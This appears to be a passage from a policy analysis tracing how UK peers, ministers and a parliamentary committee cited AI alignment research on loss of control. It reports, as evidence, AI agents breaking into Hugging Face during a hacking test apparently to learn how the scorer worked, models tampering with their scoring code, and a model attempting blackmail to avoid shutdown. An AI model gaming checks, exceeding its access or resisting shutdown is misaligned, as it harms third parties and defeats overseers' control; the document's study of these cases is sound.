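Mondaq cites OpenAI's security incident of July 2026, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, as the evidence for the claim that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The last oral evidence session was on 25 February, five months earlier, so no witness at the hearings could have been asked about the incident.

The break-in involved a real company's computers, so it can't be dismissed as contrived, as some people dismiss laboratory results like the blackmail experiment. But it can't show how often agents behave this way, or which change in their training would have prevented it. Researchers can't rerun it with one thing changed, the way they can with an experiment.

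In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. The incident therefore looks like a much more serious version of the case in which a robot turned over a Lego block to earn points. The committee wanted obligations on developers, and to support them it could have used both the phrase "overriding instructions", which describes what the agents did, and the research on flawed rewards, which offers a possible reason.

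### What peers cited

On 8 January 2026, the Lords debated whether advanced AI would remain "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5 had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, described an experiment in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer after learning it would be shut down. He called this a glimpse of what losing control looks like. He did not mention the fictional company used in the experiment, but he named the developer and said it was an experiment, so the research was easier to trace from his speech than from the expert's testimony three weeks earlier.

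Most of the other evidence in the debate was opinion. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had asked the question, said Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Goldsmith quoted the same executive's remark that people understand "maybe" 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Interpretability is incomplete, but the 3 per cent figure is a guess, and nobody has defined what the other 97 per cent would consist of.

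Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said Bengio had found that AI systems had chosen their own preservation over human safety, but he did not identify the experiments. He also cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. People had used AI agents to spy in that campaign, so it was evidence of misuse but little evidence of whether the agents had unintended goals. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, doubted the premise, saying that increasing numbers of experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without something like a body.

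Some of this material reached the chamber through a campaign group. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, for help with his speech. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, credited its briefings for her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight". Such briefings are a third way for research to reach Parliament, besides official notes and committee witnesses. Research that arrives this way is even harder to trace, because peers need not publish the briefings. A group promoting a policy also has a reason to choose the most alarming results.

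### What ministers cited

Ritchie asked the minister for the government's view on a technical solution. Viscount Camrose, now speaking for the opposition, said that nobody knew what aligning AI with society's goals would mean in practice. Lord Leong, replying just after Camrose, pointed to AISI's Alignment Project but did not say whether its research had found anything. He answered Camrose on international cooperation but not on what alignment would mean in practice.

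The other ministerial statements follow a similar pattern.

| Date | Statement | Names AISI? | What it offers from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Written answer on systems that may evade oversight | Yes | No finding |
| 8 January 2026 | Leong's reply to the Lords debate | Yes | More than 30 models tested, but no finding on alignment |
| 26 January 2026 | Answers to a Lords question on superintelligence | Yes | A sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months |
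| 5 March 2026 | Written answers on loss of control | Yes | Research in progress on models' tendency to take "misaligned actions" |
| September 2026 | Spokesperson's reaction to the committee | By description | AISI's resources, in place of a finding |

Only the January answer, recorded by Westminster Brief, reports a trend, and that trend is in what models can do. When a peer asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into embryo research to decide what superintelligence ought to do, the minister again pointed to AISI, though its tests can't be used to decide that.

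In March, an MP or peer asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began by saying that models might behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways". He used the same words to open another answer that day, about how departments would coordinate their preparations. Those words describe the risk but do not define it, and although officials often reuse approved text, the two questions were different.

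### Tracing one answer

The same wording goes back to 17 December 2025, when Narayan said in a written answer that new risks can emerge from "models behaving in unintended ways" and that many experts take seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control.

Plenty of research supports the first claim. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin, METR found frontier models tampering with the code that scored them, and Anthropic published its blackmail result seven months before the answer. METR's work would have been the best to cite, because it studied recent models and did not depend on an invented threat to replace them.

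The second claim is about expert opinion, which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group of AI researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control future AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 per cent. Most of the researchers they invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but "many experts" would still be accurate after a fairly large correction for that.

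A reader could not trace any of these works from Narayan's answer. He named no expert or experiment. He named AISI, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, is mainly about capabilities. He also named the Alignment Project, whose research had yet to produce results. Both are relevant to controlling AI, but they are not the evidence that models already behave in unintended ways.

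The wording of Narayan's answer may also help to trace its sources. It refers to "loss of control over advanced AI systems", and on 26 January a Labour peer quoted AISI's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Narayan's officials may have adapted AISI's text and left out the two adjectives that explain the concern. A reader could search for the phrase and then look for AISI's sources, but would have to know that the phrase was borrowed.

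### The reply to the committee

The first response to the committee's report came from a government spokesperson, who said that the UK hosts the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. That did not answer the committee's complaint that AISI has no power to demand a model. Ludlam and colleagues give 14 November 2026 as the deadline for the formal reply.

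Ministers were already under pressure to legislate. On 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond had asked them about the case for a cross-sector bill (Hansard, 2026). The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September still listed no bill on frontier AI.

Ministers object mainly that AI has too many uses for one law to cover. Leong told peers in January that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", where existing regulators already understand the risks. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this let developers avoid regulation. Leong said the government was still working out which level to regulate.

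The committee thought the existing approach put responsibility on the wrong people. Alignment research supports that view with a strong argument that the summaries of the committee's report don't mention. A hospital that buys a model can check how its staff use it, but it can't change the goals the model acquired in training. The July incident is even harder to address by regulating at the point of use, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, before any customer was involved.
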